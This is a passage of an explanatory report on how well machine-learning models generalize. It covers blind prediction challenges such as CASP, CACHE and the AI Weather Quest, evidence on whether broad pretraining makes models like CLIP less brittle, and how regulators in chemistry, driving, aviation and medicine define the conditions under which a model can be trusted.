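Two molecules with 40 fragments each, 30 of them shared, have a similarity score of 30/50, or 0.6. The grouping threshold in *Mol-JEPA* is 0.65, so molecules this similar could still end up on opposite sides of the split. *From Benchmark to Bench* (2026) adds a useful check by reporting how closely each test compound resembles any known drug in a public database.

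Developers can also leak answers by tuning on the test set. If 20 models are each right 70% of the time and their errors are independent, the best will score about 76% on a 200-case test by luck. A developer who picks that model and reports its score overstates its accuracy by about six points, even without training on any test cases.

Splitting data by date keeps later results out of the training set, but those results can still closely resemble earlier ones, as many of the complexes in Runs N' Poses did.

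### What sealed predictions do and don't fix

Nobody outside the organising team of a blind challenge has the answers, so entrants can't tune a model to them or quietly drop the cases that went badly. This protection is strongest when the answers don't exist yet, as with next month's weather, because existing answers, such as a company's unpublished measurements, could leak.

Even when the organisers of a blind challenge keep the answers secret, a model can predict a new protein by copying if the archive contains a very similar one. Luck also affects the ranking. If 20 entrants are equally good, the one that ranks first will look better than the rest, but will probably do worse in the next round.

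### How a round of CASP works

The best-known blind challenge is the Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction (CASP), held every two years. Laboratories tell the organisers about protein structures they expect to publish soon, and the organisers release the sequences to entrants. For the 2026 round, they planned to release sequences from late April until July 31 (CASP, 2026). For protein complexes, they first withheld the number of copies of each chain, which biologists often don't know either, and then released the target again with that information.

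Entrants submit their models before the experimental structures become public. Independent assessors then compare the models with the structures. Assessors can't enter the part of the challenge that they judge, and entrants may not contact them directly.

An average over all targets would mostly reflect the easy ones, so assessors also consider difficulty, traditionally measured by how closely known structures resemble the target. Hard targets can be scarce. CAMEO, a service that continuously tests structure predictors, classed only 25 of 283 targets as hard in one six-month period. In the 2024 round, CASP16, more than 30% of the protein complexes were highly challenging, and each group predicted only about a quarter of those correctly, according to *Assessment of Protein Complex Predictions in CASP16*.

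### Results of CASP16

In CASP16, 110 research groups submitted over 128,000 predictions for 101 targets. The table is based on *Progress and Bottlenecks for Deep Learning in Computational Structure Biology* (Kryshtafovych, Schwede and colleagues, 2026). The table's counts overlap and use different units, so they don't add up to 101.

| Category | Number tested | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Single proteins | 54 proteins or parts of proteins | Usually about as accurate as experimental error allows |
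| Protein complexes | 40 | Much better than in 2020, but weak on antibodies |
| RNA | 42 | Poor unless a related structure was known |
| Proteins with small molecules | 228 | AlphaFold 3 best, with many large errors |
| Molecules with several structures | 10 | Five partial successes, one of them fairly accurate |

For single proteins, the main score runs from 0 to 100 and measures how much of the protein's backbone is close to its experimental position. The median score of the best predictions has been above 90 since AlphaFold 2 entered in 2020, and it barely changed in 2024. *CASP16 protein monomer structure prediction assessment* reports that no fold was missed that year. Of the 21 cases with a best score below 90, 18 came from large targets of at least 500 residues. But very few targets had shallow sequence alignments, so the round barely tested proteins for which AlphaFold has the least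 evidence.

Antibodies were harder because they have not evolved together with their antigens, so an alignment probably contains little evidence of which residues touch. One group did best by combining AlphaFold with a physics-based docking program, but it still did poorly on three of eight antibody targets. For RNA, deep learning was no better than traditional methods. Kryshtafovych and colleagues think the main reason is a lack of training data, since the Protein Data Bank released only 116 RNA-only structures in 2024.

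AlphaFold 3 placed small molecules with a median error of just over 1 Å, well below that of the traditional program AutoDock Vina. These cases were fairly easy, though, because drug companies had supplied sets of related compounds for well-studied proteins, and the archive already held similar complexes. Only one target in the round came from a search for new classes of compound, and one group placed its molecule accurately.

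Predictions of how tightly the molecules bind were much worse. Their rank correlation with experiment (Kendall's τ) was only 0.42, which means they put about 71% of pairs in the right order, ignoring ties, compared with 50% by chance. Giving entrants the experimental structures did not help, so errors in the predicted poses cannot have been the main problem.

The results for molecules with several structures fit the earlier evidence that AlphaFold relies on folds from its training data. All five partial successes had partial templates in the archive, though the assessors found it hard to tell whether the models had copied them. According to *Modeling Alternative Conformational States in CASP16*, the best approaches generated many AlphaFold 2 models and selected among them by estimated quality. The same kind of selection had discarded most of the second folds in the test of 92 fold-switching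 proteins, so it may work only for some kinds of structural change.

### CASP17

CASP17's organisers chose its categories to cover these weaknesses. They asked laboratories for antibody complexes, RNA and DNA without known relatives, very large proteins, proteins with shallow alignments, and molecules with several measured structures. Entrants must also estimate the accuracy of their own RNA, DNA and ligand predictions, which will help show how many errors those estimates miss.

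The prediction season closed on September 11, 2026, and the organisers plan to publish the results at the end of November. Average scores may well fall from 2024 even if every method has improved, because the targets are harder. To measure progress, the assessors would need to run an unchanged older program on the new targets.

### Finding molecules that bind

CASP tests predictions of where a molecule sits once it has bound, while the CACHE challenges (Critical Assessment of Computational Hit-finding Experiments) test predictions of whether it binds at all. Each team chooses up to 100 commercially available compounds, which the organisers buy and test in the laboratory. Teams with promising compounds then choose up to 50 similar ones for a second round.

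The first challenge used part of LRRK2, a protein involved in Parkinson's disease. No molecule was known to bind to that part. In *CACHE Challenge #1*, Li, Ackloo and colleagues report that 23 teams chose 1,955 molecules, of which 73 (3.7%) bound in the first test. After the second round, seven families of molecules had passed two different tests. They bound weakly, reaching half their maximum binding at concentrations of 18 to 140 micromolar, while many drugs need less than a thousandth of that.

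Five of the seven successful teams used deep learning, but methods that used machine learning to speed up the search did about as well as exhaustive docking. The newer methods therefore had no clear advantage in finding binders for a protein with none known.

Later challenges used better-studied proteins, so researchers could see how much successful molecules differed from known ones. In *CACHE Challenge #3* (2026), 23 groups chose 1,739 molecules for Mac1, the coronavirus protein that also appears in the co-folding tests. Over 85% were chemically new, yet the best confirmed ones resembled published compounds. Matthieu Schapira, CACHE's lead scientist, called finding truly new frameworks "a nearly insurmountable challenge" in Conscience's *CACHE Challenge #3 identifies four ‘hits’ for potential coronavirus treatment*. The target of the fourth challenge already had over 800 known binders,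 and CACHE reports that only one team found a clearly new molecule with strong experimental support.

Proposing new molecules is easy, so counting them would have made the methods look far better than the laboratory tests did. The tests don't show what caused the failures. The models might be worse at judging molecules unlike the known binders, or fewer of those molecules might bind.

### Predicting drug properties

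A molecule that binds to its target can still fail as a drug because the body absorbs it poorly or breaks it down too quickly. The OpenADMET–ExpansionRx challenge, which ran from October 27, 2025 to January 19, 2026, tested predictions of properties like these on unpublished company data. Over 370 teams took part, and the data contained 25,000 measurements on more than 7,000 compounds, according to Collaborative Drug Discovery's *Applying Real-World Drug Discovery Experience in the OpenADMET ExpansionRx Blind Challenge* (2026).

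Entrants received some of the data for training and could check their progress on a live leaderboard. OpenADMET counted over 4,000 submissions, or about 11 per entrant. That would have given teams many chances to tune their models to the leaderboard, so the organisers based the final ranking on a separate held-out set (Collaborative Drug Discovery, *ExpansionRx–OpenADMET Blind Challenge*, 2025).

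The training and test compounds came from the same company's dataset, so many were probably related. This split is realistic for a chemist who already has measurements from a project and wants to predict the next compound, but it is a weaker test of how a model would do on a project with no measurements.

The ranking also doesn't show why the best teams won, because teams differ in data, experience and effort as well as in their models. A Collaborative Drug Discovery webinar featuring two leading entrants advertised the lesson that "Foundation models consistently outperform alternatives". But *Descriptor-First Approach for ADMET Prediction in the PolarisHub Antiviral Challenge* describes an entry that came third in an earlier challenge by using calculated chemical properties instead of a complex network design. Isolating the effect of one factor would take an experiment that held the others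 constant.

### Forecasting weather weeks ahead

The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) started the AI Weather Quest in August 2025. Every week, teams submit global forecasts of temperature, air pressure and rainfall for days 19 to 25 and 26 to 32. For each place and time of year, the organisers divide past weather into five equally common ranges, and teams give a probability for each range.

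The score compares a forecast with climatology, which always gives each range 20%. Let Fₖ be the forecast probability that the outcome falls in range k or a lower one, and let Oₖ be 1 if it does and 0 if it doesn't. Then

RPS = Σ (Fₖ − Oₖ)²

skill = 1 − (average RPS of the forecast) / (average RPS of climatology)

A perfect forecast has a skill of 1, and one no better than climatology has a skill of 0.

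Few models score much above 0 this far ahead. In the first season, September to November 2025, the best entry, MicroDuet, had a skill of only 0.06–0.07 for rainfall (Guan, Mouatadid and colleagues, 2026, *Advancing Subseasonal Forecasting with Machine Learning*). The physics-based models of all six weather agencies in the comparison scored below 0, even after a standard correction.

MicroDuet uses machine learning to correct ECMWF's physics-based model, so it is not a pure AI forecast. In *The AI Weather Quest*, Talib, Loegel and colleagues (2026) report that MicroDuet significantly outperformed the ECMWF model on every variable at both lead times over the first two seasons. The best purely data-driven model had a clear advantage only for rainfall.

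Five models beat climatology at both lead times in the first season and seven in the second, which Talib and colleagues took as a sign that teams were improving their models. But a later analysis in ECMWF's *Advisory Board Meeting #1 Summary of results* (2026) found that the number of established models with positive skill stayed fairly stable and that most of the growth came from new entrants. Skill was also especially high during the current El Niño–Southern Oscillation event and recent heatwaves, so some periods may have been easier to forecast.

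The Quest is less independent than CASP. ECMWF runs it, scores it and enters its own models, and some ECMWF staff co-authored the MicroDuet paper. This probably has little effect on the scores, since the scoring code is public and nobody can know the weather in advance.

### Which failures a blind challenge would find

Some of the most interesting categories have very few cases. If a method succeeds on five of eight antibody targets, the 95% confidence interval for its true success rate runs from about 24% to 91%. Rare failures may not appear at all. A problem that affects 1% of proteins would be absent from a random set of 54 more than half the time.

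CASP's targets are not a random sample of proteins, because they depend on what laboratories choose to study and manage to solve. CASP could reveal AlphaFold's trouble with proteins that have a second fold, and CASP16 showed that current methods handle multiple structures poorly. But it would miss most mutations that stop a protein from folding, because there would be no structure to compare with the prediction. Abriata and Dal Peraro (2025) list the effects of mutations among the problems that remain after CASP16, but a proper test of destabilising mutations would have to use measurements of stability instead.

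CASP would also miss the co-folding models' error of placing a ligand in a pocket altered to prevent binding, because nobody had made the altered proteins. CACHE comes closer to testing for this error because its laboratories test molecules that may not bind. More than 96% of the molecules that teams first chose for LRRK2 showed no binding in the first test. If teams had to submit a probability of binding for each molecule, CACHE could also show whether their methods assign lower probabilities to the molecules that fail.

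Blind games between Go programs would almost certainly have missed the cyclic attack, which years of ordinary use had not revealed. An open contest to beat a fixed program would be more likely to find such an attack, judging by the few teams that beat OpenAI's Dota program. Chess fortresses occur in tournaments, but so rarely that a set of composed positions is a much quicker test.

For weather, how well a blind challenge tests generalization depends on what it measures. The Quest puts a week just inside the warmest fifth in the same category as one that breaks the record by 5 °C, so it would not detect that a model underestimates record heat. Guan and colleagues tested a version of their method on the most extreme 5% of outcomes at either end, but they used past years, and such weeks are far more common than record-breaking ones.

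ECMWF is adding the number of tropical storm days to the Quest, but that number doesn't measure how strong the storms become. A real-time challenge that scored the storms' central pressure would soon have exposed the FourCastNet models trained without strong cyclones. But forecasters might have to wait decades to test operational models on a cyclone stronger than any in their training data, whereas researchers can remove storms from the training data and run the test now.

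## Whether broad pretraining makes models less brittle

Developers can try to leave as few gaps as possible in a model's training data by pretraining it, which means training it on very broad data before adapting it to a particular task. This could make the model less brittle because fewer inputs would be unfamiliar, and because the model might learn features that still work on the unfamiliar ones. For example, a model trained on photographs, paintings and cartoons of dogs might also recognise an embroidered dog. Sceptics accept only the first effect. They think broad data widens the range of inputs a model can handle, but that the model does as badly as ever outside that range.

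"Less brittle" can mean that a model fails less often on natural distribution shifts, that an opponent has more trouble making it fail, or that users can better predict its failures. Most of the research is about natural shifts.

### Separating robustness from accuracy

Much of the evidence comes from ImageNet, a set of photographs in 1,000 categories. Researchers have built shifted versions of its test set from sketches, artworks and objects in odd positions. Models that do better on ImageNet usually do better on these too, so a higher score on a shifted test may only mean that the model is better in general.

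Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, deal with this by defining effective robustness:

ρ = A₂ − β(A₁)

Here A₁ is the model's accuracy on the ordinary test and A₂ is its accuracy on the shifted one. The function β gives the A₂ expected of a standard ImageNet model with the same A₁. The researchers estimated it from 78 such models.

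One version of CLIP, an image model that OpenAI released in 2021, scores 68.34% on ImageNet and 44.78% on sketches. A standard model with the same ImageNet score would get about 14% of the sketches right, so CLIP's effective robustness, the difference between the two sketch scores, is about 31 percentage points. High effective robustness does not mean that the shift is harmless, since CLIP's accuracy still drops by almost 24 points from ImageNet to sketches.

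A method can also raise effective robustness while making a model less accurate. Taori and colleagues studied classifiers trained to withstand tiny malicious changes to images. On one test of similar video frames, these classifiers' effective robustness averaged 6.7 points, but among models of one common design, the training lowered accuracy on those frames by 8.5 points on average.

Training on more diverse data was the only method that improved robustness to several natural shifts across the 204 models tested. The gains were small, at 1.1 to 2.1 points for three of the best models, and a large dataset did not guarantee them. One model trained on 300 million Google images had an effective robustness of −0.23 points.

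### What made CLIP more robust

CLIP learned from 400 million images and their captions. One network turns an image into a list of numbers, another does the same for text, and training makes the two lists similar when the image and caption belong together. To classify a picture, CLIP compares it with phrases such as "a photo of a dog" and picks the closest, so it needs no training on the categories in the test.

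*Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021) introduced CLIP and reported that it reduced the gap between accuracy on ImageNet and accuracy under distribution shift by up to 75%. But the benefit almost disappeared when the developers fitted a classifier to CLIP's features using ImageNet's training images. Accuracy on ImageNet rose by 9.2 points to 85.4%, while average accuracy on the shifted tests fell slightly. Adapting a broad model to a narrow task may therefore remove much of its robustness.

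CLIP differed from earlier models in several ways. In *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*, Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022) tried to separate the effects of these differences on robustness. They recovered the original Flickr text for 463,622 ImageNet photographs, then trained one model on the images with their text and another on the same images with ordinary category labels. The text made the model no more robust. Earlier experiments had shown that training on a random subset of the data changes accuracy but not effective robustness, which made dataset size an unlikely cause. Fang and colleagues concluded that CLIP owed its robustness almost entirely to its more diverse training images.

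Language may still help a little. In later experiments by Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (*When and How Does CLIP Enable Domain and Compositional Generalization?*, 2025), more diverse images made both CLIP and ordinary classifiers more robust, but CLIP consistently did better.

### Similar images in the training data

Diverse data might help only because it contains images like those in the test. CLIP's developers looked for duplicates of test images in the training data and found that they rarely changed a test score by more than 0.1 points. But training images that resemble test images can help without being duplicates.

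In *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*, Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023) removed every training image that resembled a test sketch more closely than anything in ImageNet did. They took out 8.3 million of about 200 million images and retrained CLIP. Its accuracy on sketches fell from 50.21% to 44.78%. A standard ImageNet model would have scored about 14%, so close matches explained only a small part of CLIP's advantage.

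Many sketches remained in the training data, however. If a test sketch showed a dog, the researchers removed similar sketches of dogs but left sketches of other things. Several of them later ran a stricter test in *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2024). They trained a classifier to recognise artistic styles and used it to collect 57 million natural images with almost no drawings, paintings or other renditions. They then compared CLIP trained on these images with CLIP trained on the same number chosen at random from the full collection. The two models scored about the same on natural images (36.88% and 37.62%), but on renditions the first scored 21.98% and the second 40.66%.

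This is the best evidence that broad data mostly shifts where models fail. The gap was similar for training sets of 4 million to 57 million images, so more photographs did not make up for the missing styles. The strict filter probably removed some unusual photographs too, but that cannot explain much of the difference, because replacing 13 million of the natural images with renditions raised the score to 40.48%.

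### Learning sketches from paintings

The two CLIP models above differed in whether they had trained on renditions at all. Kempf and colleagues tested whether other artistic styles help with an unseen one. They kept the training sets to similar sizes and tested each model on sketches from the same categories:

| Training images | Accuracy on sketches |
|---|---|
| Almost only photographs | 19.5% |
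| Photographs and four other styles, but no sketches | 30.1% |
| The same, plus sketches of other categories on the test's answer list | 28.1% |
| The same, plus sketches of categories not on the answer list | 36.9% |
| All styles, including sketches of the tested categories | 44.3% |

Training on the other styles closed about 43% of the gap between training on photographs and training on the right sketches. The model must have learned something that carries over between styles, much as translocation lets a weather model use storms from elsewhere. This makes the sceptical view too strong, although training on the right sketches helped far more. Even the diverse training failed on quickdraw images, which are very simple line drawings. Kempf and colleagues suggest this is because these drawings share too few features with the other styles.

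Oddly, in the third row, adding sketches of some categories made the model slightly worse at recognising sketches of others. It may have learned the shortcut of assigning every sketch to one of the categories it had seen sketched. In the fourth row, those categories were not possible answers, so this shortcut could not cause errors.

The benefits of diverse training data also take longer to appear. *Facts in Stats* (2025) reports that, in experiments with small language models, the most varied data gave the best generalization only when the models trained for long enough. With less training, moderately varied data worked better.

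### Distortions designed to be new

Blurred and noisy photographs are common on the web, so they no longer test how a broadly trained model handles unfamiliar images. Li, Klein and colleagues (2025), in *LAION-C*, therefore created six artificial distortions. One rebuilds a picture out of smaller pictures, and another covers it with unrelated image patches. The researchers tested 58 vision models and 19 people, who saw each image for 2.5 seconds and chose one of 16 categories.

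The best models matched or beat the best people on most image distortions, although people did better on the strongest version of one that broke the picture into bent vertical lines. A few years earlier, people had clearly outperformed models on distorted images. This is evidence that models have improved outside their training data.

The models still made many errors on distorted images. One large model pretrained on web images got 99.8% of undistorted pictures right but only 45.2% of the tiled ones and 24.6% of those covered with patches. After training on the distortions, it scored 80.6% and 67.4%, so the images had contained much more usable information than it had first used. Whether this counts as brittleness depends on what would be used instead of the model. On the patched images, the best model did better than people. But Li and colleagues picked the best of 58 models for each distortion,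 and a user has to choose a model without knowing which distortion will come up.

### Broad models in science

A medical example shows how effective robustness and ordinary accuracy can be confused. *nnFoundation* (2026) describes a model pretrained on varied three-dimensional medical scans. Its developers adapted it to one dataset and tested it on another from different hospitals and scanners. They scored it with Dice, which measures from 0 to 100 how well the model's outline of a structure overlaps the correct one. A model trained from scratch scored 70.4 on the new scans, 87.4% of its score on familiar ones. Pretraining raised the score on the new scans by 4.5 points and the share retained by 1.4 percentage points.

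These figures imply that the score on familiar scans rose from about 80.5 to 84.3. If the pretrained model had retained only 87.4% of that, it would have scored about 73.7 on the new scans. Roughly three-quarters of the gain therefore came from better general performance, and only about one point came from handling the shift better. A hospital would welcome the whole gain, but it is weak evidence that pretraining makes models less brittle.

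For weather, Microsoft's Aurora is the best-known broad model. It trained on climate simulations and several weather datasets, whereas GraphCast trained mainly on ERA5. *A Foundation Model for the Earth System* (2024) reports that Aurora matched or beat GraphCast on 94% of forecast targets, and that adding more varied datasets improved its accuracy. Aurora also has about 35 times as many parameters, so its lead can't be credited to data alone. The scores measure average performance, which barely changed for FourCastNet when researchers removed every strong tropical cyclone from its training data. Climate simulations might contain extremes that are missing from ERA5, but showing that these help would require a similar experiment on Aurora.

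Protein language models learn from millions of sequences across many protein families by predicting hidden residues. To judge a mutation, they compare the probabilities they give to the two residues:

score = log P(mutant residue) − log P(original residue)

A low score suggests that the mutation is harmful. Alignment-based predictors learn instead from the protein's relatives. If broad pretraining helps with unfamiliar proteins, language models should have their greatest advantage over alignment-based predictors on proteins with few known relatives. An overall score on ProteinGym, a collection of 217 large mutation experiments, can't show whether they do, because it averages over proteins with many relatives and those with few.

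Making protein language models larger seems to help less as they grow. *From Words to Amino Acids* (2026) tested predictions from each layer of the ESM2 models on ProteinGym. Models with 650 million or more parameters already did well by their middle layers, and the later layers added little. But *ProtLingo* (2026) found that larger models still generally scored best on ProteinGym and another benchmark.

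The clearest contrast between broad and narrow training comes from interatomic potentials, which estimate the energy of an arrangement of atoms much faster than quantum-mechanical calculations can. *Surface Stability Modeling with Universal Machine Learning Interatomic Potentials* (2025) tested them on cleavage energy, the energy needed to split a crystal:

cleavage energy = (E_split − E_whole) / 2A

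Here E_whole and E_split are the energies of the same atoms before and after the split, and A is the area of each of the two new surfaces. Potentials trained on OMat24, a large materials dataset, all had an R² above 0.88, where 1 is a perfect score. One trained on OC20, a dataset for research on catalysts, scored −2.562, so its squared errors were more than 3.5 times as large as those from always guessing the average.

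OC20 contains surfaces with molecules attached but no whole crystals, and the formula needs the energy of both. This probably explains the failure, as the paper suggests. If so, the potentials trained on OMat24 did better because their data included whole crystals, and the result is only weak evidence on whether broader training data helps with new kinds of material.

Even "universal" potentials have such gaps. *Universal Machine Learning Potentials under Pressure* (Loew, Schmidt and colleagues, 2025) tested them from 0 to 150 gigapascals, about 1.5 million times atmospheric pressure. They were accurate at ordinary pressure but got considerably worse as pressure rose. Extra training on high-pressure structures easily improved them. These potentials are called universal because they cover nearly all the chemical elements, but that coverage did not prepare them for high pressure. They may not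 work well on separate molecules either, according to *UMA* (2025). It reports that training one family of models across several areas of chemistry helped generalization.

### Altered pictures and reworded questions

General language and vision models have the broadest training, but they can still fail when familiar material is changed slightly. In *Vision Language Models are Biased* (2025), five models were shown pictures such as a puma with an extra leg and asked whether the animal had four legs. They were right on every unaltered picture but on only 25.11% of the altered ones, where random guessing would have scored 50%. In a related counting test, removing the background raised accuracy by 21 percentage points, so the familiar scene seems to have pushed the models toward the usual answer.

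Rewording a question can lower scores too. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) tested six language models on reworded questions from MMLU, a widely used set of multiple-choice exam questions. When the questions referred to their subject indirectly, average accuracy fell by 20 points in law and ethics. The paper attributes the drop to models having memorized the original questions, though indirect wording may also make a question harder for anyone. DeepSeek-R1 lost little accuracy, but its original score was low.

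The results were more mixed in *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (2026), which turned 100 school mathematics problems into 4,473 variants. Four models coped well with superficial changes and reliably refused to answer when a problem lacked essential information. But they often failed when a problem contained conflicting instructions or rested on an impossible premise.

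Broad training did not prevent such failures in the models tested. But the models in that study included o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, and the puma test dates from 2025, so current models may do much better on both.

### Attacks on broad models

Researchers chose the extra leg because they expected it to fool the models, so the 25% score is weak evidence of how the models perform on ordinary photographs. A real opponent would go further and search for the change that worked best.

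There is little sign that broad pretraining protects models against adversarial attacks. *Benchmarking Zero-Shot Robustness of Multimodal Foundation Models* (2024) found that CLIP was not robust to these attacks or to artificial distortions, though it did well on natural distribution shifts. The transformer-based Go program is not evidence either way, because it learned only from self-play and so had no broader training than KataGo. A useful experiment would measure how much compute an attacker needs to defeat a broad model and a narrow one of equal accuracy, as Tseng and colleagues did for different versions of KataGo.

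### Foreseeing the failures of a broad model

Broad training can make failures harder to foresee, because users have more trouble telling what the training data left out. CLIP read digitally rendered text well but correctly identified only 88% of the handwritten digits in a standard test, fewer than a very simple classifier working directly from the pixels. Its developers searched the training data, 400 million images from the internet, and found almost none that resembled the test digits, a gap few people would have guessed. They acknowledged that CLIP was meant to "circumvent" brittleness by making everything familiar, and that this approach is easy to defeat.

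How easy a picture is for people is also an unreliable guide to whether a model will get it right. In photographs of cats and dogs, the breeds that were hardest for CLIP tended to be hard for people too. But when Li and colleagues compared errors on their distorted images, the agreement between models and people ranged from 0 to 0.4, on a scale where 0 means no more overlap than chance and 1 means errors on exactly the same images.

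Measurements of a network's internals may help predict its robustness. *Pretraining Shapes Spectral Structure* (2026) reports that statistics of a model's weights or internal features predicted its robustness in all 15 groups of models tested, with absolute correlations between 0.714 and 1. But the best statistic differed between groups, and narrow training data could reverse the relationship, so a high value indicated a robust model in one group and a fragile one in another. Such a statistic could help a user choose between similar models, but it would not identify the inputs on which the chosen model will fail.

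## Stating where a narrow tool can be trusted

Developers can state the conditions under which tests have shown that a model works as claimed, even if they can't list every input on which it will fail. These conditions are the model's operating envelope. Chemical regulators have asked for one since 2004. Driving, aviation and medicine have their own versions, with different rules for cases outside the envelope.

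### A domain for chemical predictions

Regulators sometimes accept a computer's prediction of a chemical's toxicity instead of a laboratory test. The prediction usually comes from a quantitative structure–activity relationship (QSAR), a model that estimates an effect from features of the molecule, called descriptors, such as its weight.

In November 2004, the member countries of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) agreed on five principles for judging these models. Under the OECD's *Principles for the Validation, for Regulatory Purposes, of (Quantitative) Structure-Activity Relationship Models* (2004), a model needs a clearly defined effect to predict, an unambiguous algorithm, suitable measures of performance and, if possible, an explanation of the mechanism. It also needs "a defined domain of applicability", because any such model gives reliable predictions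 for only some types of chemical.

Guidance from the OECD (2007) uses alcohols to illustrate a model's domain. If a model has learned from ethanol, propanol, butanol, hexanol and heptanol how narcotic effect rises with molecular weight, then pentanol is inside its domain. Methanol is outside because it is lighter than any of them, and octanol because it is heavier.

A range for each descriptor can miss odd combinations, like the house of 190 square metres with a single room. A common alternative is leverage, which measures how far a chemical is from the centre of the training data and takes account of how the descriptors vary together. With one descriptor, it is

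h = 1/n + (x − x̄)² / Σ(xᵢ − x̄)²

Here x is the new chemical's value, the xᵢ are the values of the n training chemicals, and x̄ is their average. With several descriptors, the formula becomes h = xᵀ(XᵀX)⁻¹x, where x lists the new chemical's descriptors after an initial 1, and each row of X does the same for a training chemical. The usual cut-off is

h* = 3p/n

where p is the number of descriptors plus one. The training chemicals have an average leverage of p/n, so the cut-off is three times the average.

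Suppose a model predicts the toxicity of aldehydes, a family of carbon compounds, from their number of carbon atoms, and its ten training chemicals have 1 to 10 carbons. The average is 5.5, the sum in the formula is 82.5, and the cut-off is 6/10, or 0.6. An aldehyde with 12 carbons has a leverage of 0.61, so the rule excludes it. One with 11 carbons has a leverage of 0.47 and passes, although it is larger than anything in the training data. Accepting it would be a mistake, because the OECD guidance cites a study in which aldehydes with more than 10 carbons acted through a different mechanism and no longer followed the pattern of the smaller ones.

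Leverage can also fail to reveal a gap in the middle of the data. If the training aldehydes had 1, 2, 3, 8, 9 and 10 carbons, one with 6 would have a leverage of only 0.17, almost the lowest possible, even though the training set contained nothing close to it.

The OECD's example has 86 training chemicals and one descriptor, which gives a leverage cut-off of about 0.07. Two of the eight test chemicals exceeded it, but so did six of the training chemicals. High leverage is therefore a reason for caution, but it doesn't prove that a prediction is wrong.

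Low leverage is weak evidence that a prediction can be trusted if the descriptors omit a feature that affects the outcome. Adding a halogen atom such as chlorine to a simple hydrocarbon chain does not change how the chemical affects fish, and simple esters affect fish in the same way as these chains. But a halogen attached to a particular carbon atom in an ester makes the molecule reactive and far more toxic. A model trained on chemicals with each feature separately could treat a chemical that combines them as similar to its training data.

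Regulators also check individual predictions, because even a valid model can produce unacceptable ones, according to the OECD's *(Q)SAR Assessment Framework* (2023). Assessors should normally set aside a prediction for a chemical clearly outside the model's domain, but they may make an exception if, for example, no laboratory test is technically possible. For chemicals near the boundary, they need to judge reliability separately. The European Chemicals Agency says the framework documents how the agency has already assessed such predictions for ten years under REACH, the EU's main chemicals law.

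A developer can usually improve a model's measured performance by narrowing its domain, so a buyer needs to know both the score and how many of the intended cases fall inside that domain.

### Roads, aircraft and hospitals

SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), better known as J3016, provides the standard vocabulary for automated driving. It defines an operational design domain (ODD) as the conditions under which a driving system is designed to function. An ODD might cover motorways in daylight without snow. The ISO standard *Road Vehicles* (2023) specifies how to write an ODD, and *Best Practice for Describing an Operational Design Domain*, from the industry consortium AVSC, lists variables that a company might include.

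J3016 also separates systems by who must respond when something goes wrong. At Level 3, a person must take over when the car signals. At Level 4, the car must reach a safe state without help, for example by pulling over when snow starts. But J3016 defines terms and does not set a safety test. A company chooses its own ODD, and saying that a car is "designed to function" there is weaker than showing that it does.

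The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), in its concept paper of March 2024, asks applicants to define an operational domain for the whole system and a more detailed operational design domain (ODD) for the part that contains the machine-learning model. Applicants use the ODD to decide which training data to collect and what to monitor in flight. The paper covers only models that stay frozen after approval. EASA also said it would not initially accept machine learning in items with the two highest assurance levels for airborne systems, where a failure could do the most harm. This limit is useful when nobody can be sure that the ODD is complete, because it restricts how much damage a failure could do.

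None of this is settled yet. In November 2025, EASA proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI for a three-month consultation, according to AINonline's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (2025). A paper that EASA (2026) prepared for a September conference still describes them as proposed. In June 2026, the agency published a draft of its next concept paper, which adds systems that operate without a person present and reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error training that game programs use. Comments on that draft closed on August 12.

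In the United States, a company applying to sell a medical device must state its intended use, including the condition and patients it is for. Software approved to look for strokes in adults' brain scans is not approved for children's scans. Doctors may still use a device in other ways, so the statement limits the company's claims more than it limits how hospitals use the device.

AI software raises a further problem because its maker may want to retrain it after approval. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) handles this with a predetermined change control plan, which describes the intended changes, the methods for developing and testing them, and their likely effects (Vecchione, *FDA issues guidance on predetermined change control plan*). If the FDA authorises the plan, the company can make those changes without a new marketing application. The agency first published final guidance in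 December 2024, and the current version is its *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025).

Suppose a company trained its software on images from two makes of scanner and expects to add a third. Its plan could require the retrained software to reach a set accuracy on the new scanner without losing accuracy on the old ones. Checking the old scanners matters because retraining can move a weakness instead of removing it, as it did with KataGo. But the plan covers only changes the company foresees.

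### Too many combinations to test

Even a small system can have an enormous number of possible situations. Stefani, Christensen and colleagues (2026), in *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems*, studied VerticalCAS, an experimental system that tells pilots to climb or descend to avoid another aircraft. It has five main inputs. The researchers divided each into ranges:

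| Input | Ranges |
|---|---|
| Difference in altitude | 100 |
| Own rate of climb or descent | 32 |
| Other aircraft's rate of climb or descent | 32 |
| Seconds until the aircraft are closest | 60 |
| Previous advice to the pilot | 9 |

Multiplying these gives 55,296,000 combinations. The researchers cut this to 192,000 by assuming that the other aircraft flies level and by ignoring the previous advice. Their existing simulations contained 1.97 million data points but covered only 6,455 of the remaining combinations, or 3.36%.

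They then removed cases in which a collision seemed impossible. With τ seconds left, and a maximum climb or descent of 3,200 feet per minute, the largest altitude difference worth testing is

h = 100 + (3,200/60) · τ feet, up to 1,500 feet

With 10 seconds left, for example, this is about 633 feet. The researchers also removed cases in which the aircraft were already moving apart vertically. These two steps left 76,416 combinations, and the simulations covered 2.62% of them.

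Stefani and colleagues argue that this reduction kept every safety-relevant combination. That is true only under their assumptions, because real aircraft climb and descend, and the previous advice can affect the next. Removing diverging aircraft is also doubtful, because a wrong instruction could turn a safe encounter into a dangerous one, which is the kind of error a test should find. The study is a demonstration of the method, though, and it produces a list of untested combinations that engineers can simulate next.

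Full coverage would not prove that the system is safe. A combination counts as covered if it has one data point, even if the advice there was wrong. A network may also give very different outputs for two neighbouring inputs, so correct advice at one point does not guarantee correct advice across the whole range.

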